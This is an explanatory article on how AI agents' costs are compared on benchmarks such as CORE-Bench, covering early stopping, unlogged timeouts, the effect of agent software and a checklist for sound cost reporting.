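An agent can have a low average cost because it works efficiently or because it gives up. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents on 39 tasks from an improved version of CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper by running its code. On one task, GPT-5.4 failed after 8 messages using an agent program called CORE-Agent. It had missed a script one folder deeper and taken an answer from an unrelated dataset. The same model solved the task in 35 messages with another agent program and in 56 with a third, so the failed run was almost certainly the cheapest of the three.

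Stopping early is the right decision on a hopeless task, but an average cost doesn't show whether an agent stopped on hopeless tasks or on ones it could have solved. Bai and colleagues removed the effect of early stopping by comparing coding agents only on tasks that they all solved, although this leaves out the hardest tasks.

Artificial Analysis's September results are similarly ambiguous. On a test of professional work, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rating fell by about 45 points. Astra may have stopped before the work was good enough, but Artificial Analysis reports only that the lower turn count and the lower rating occurred together.

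Missing records can also make an average cost look too low. For one agent, Nadgir and colleagues excluded two timed-out tasks from the mean because the software had not logged their resource use. Timed-out runs are often expensive. If the other 37 tasks cost $1 each and the two missing ones cost $5 each, the true average would be about $1.21 instead of $1.

When accuracy is high and the records are complete, cost can distinguish between equally accurate agents. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort each solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60 percent less.

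The agent software can matter more than the model in these comparisons. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9 percent of the CORE-Bench tasks in Codex but only 51.3 percent in CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent also didn't use caching, which raised its costs. In *DataSpace*, MiMo-V2.5 solved between 31 and 46 percent of the tasks depending on which of five agent programs ran it. Kapoor and colleagues report that two set-ups cost $171 and $1,577 on a web benchmark, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points, and they attribute the difference in cost to the software. But the set-ups used different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of the model.

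### What a sound report must contain

Readers can only check or update a cost comparison if the report provides enough detail. At a minimum, it should include:

- the success rate and the average cost from the same runs, with the number of tasks and a margin of error for both;
- separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens, along with the prices used and their date, so that a reader can recalculate the cost when prices change;
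- the exact model, effort setting and agent software, and any limits on turns, tokens or time, because changing any of these can move an agent on the chart;
- the cost of every attempt, including retries, failures and timeouts, and the signal that triggered each retry;
- separate costs for solved and failed tasks, so that an agent that gives up early doesn't simply look efficient;
- the time taken, listed separately from the cost;
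- the result of a simple baseline, such as calling the model directly and retrying after a detectable failure.

A single score that combines accuracy and tokens, such as OckBench's, can't replace these figures because it depends on someone else's judgment of how many extra tokens a gain in accuracy justifies.

Budanaz and colleagues ran identical agents 20 times on the same kernels and found so much variation that a comparison on 40 kernels, with one run each, could reliably detect only cost differences of about 1.4 times or more. Many advertised savings are smaller than that. The researchers therefore run both versions of an agent on the same tasks and class each result as different, equivalent or inconclusive. Their default margin for equivalent success rates is ten percentage points, which is generous, since many buyers would care about a drop of five.

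With this method, they tested an instruction telling agents to keep every message brief. Across five set-ups, the success rate and the speed of the resulting code were equivalent with and without the instruction. But when the agents wrote in C, the instruction cut the cost of running OpenAI's open model OSS-120B by a factor of 1.54 and raised the cost of running Qwen3.8-27B by a factor of 1.33. An average over the two models would have hidden that the instruction made Qwen3.8-27B use more tokens.
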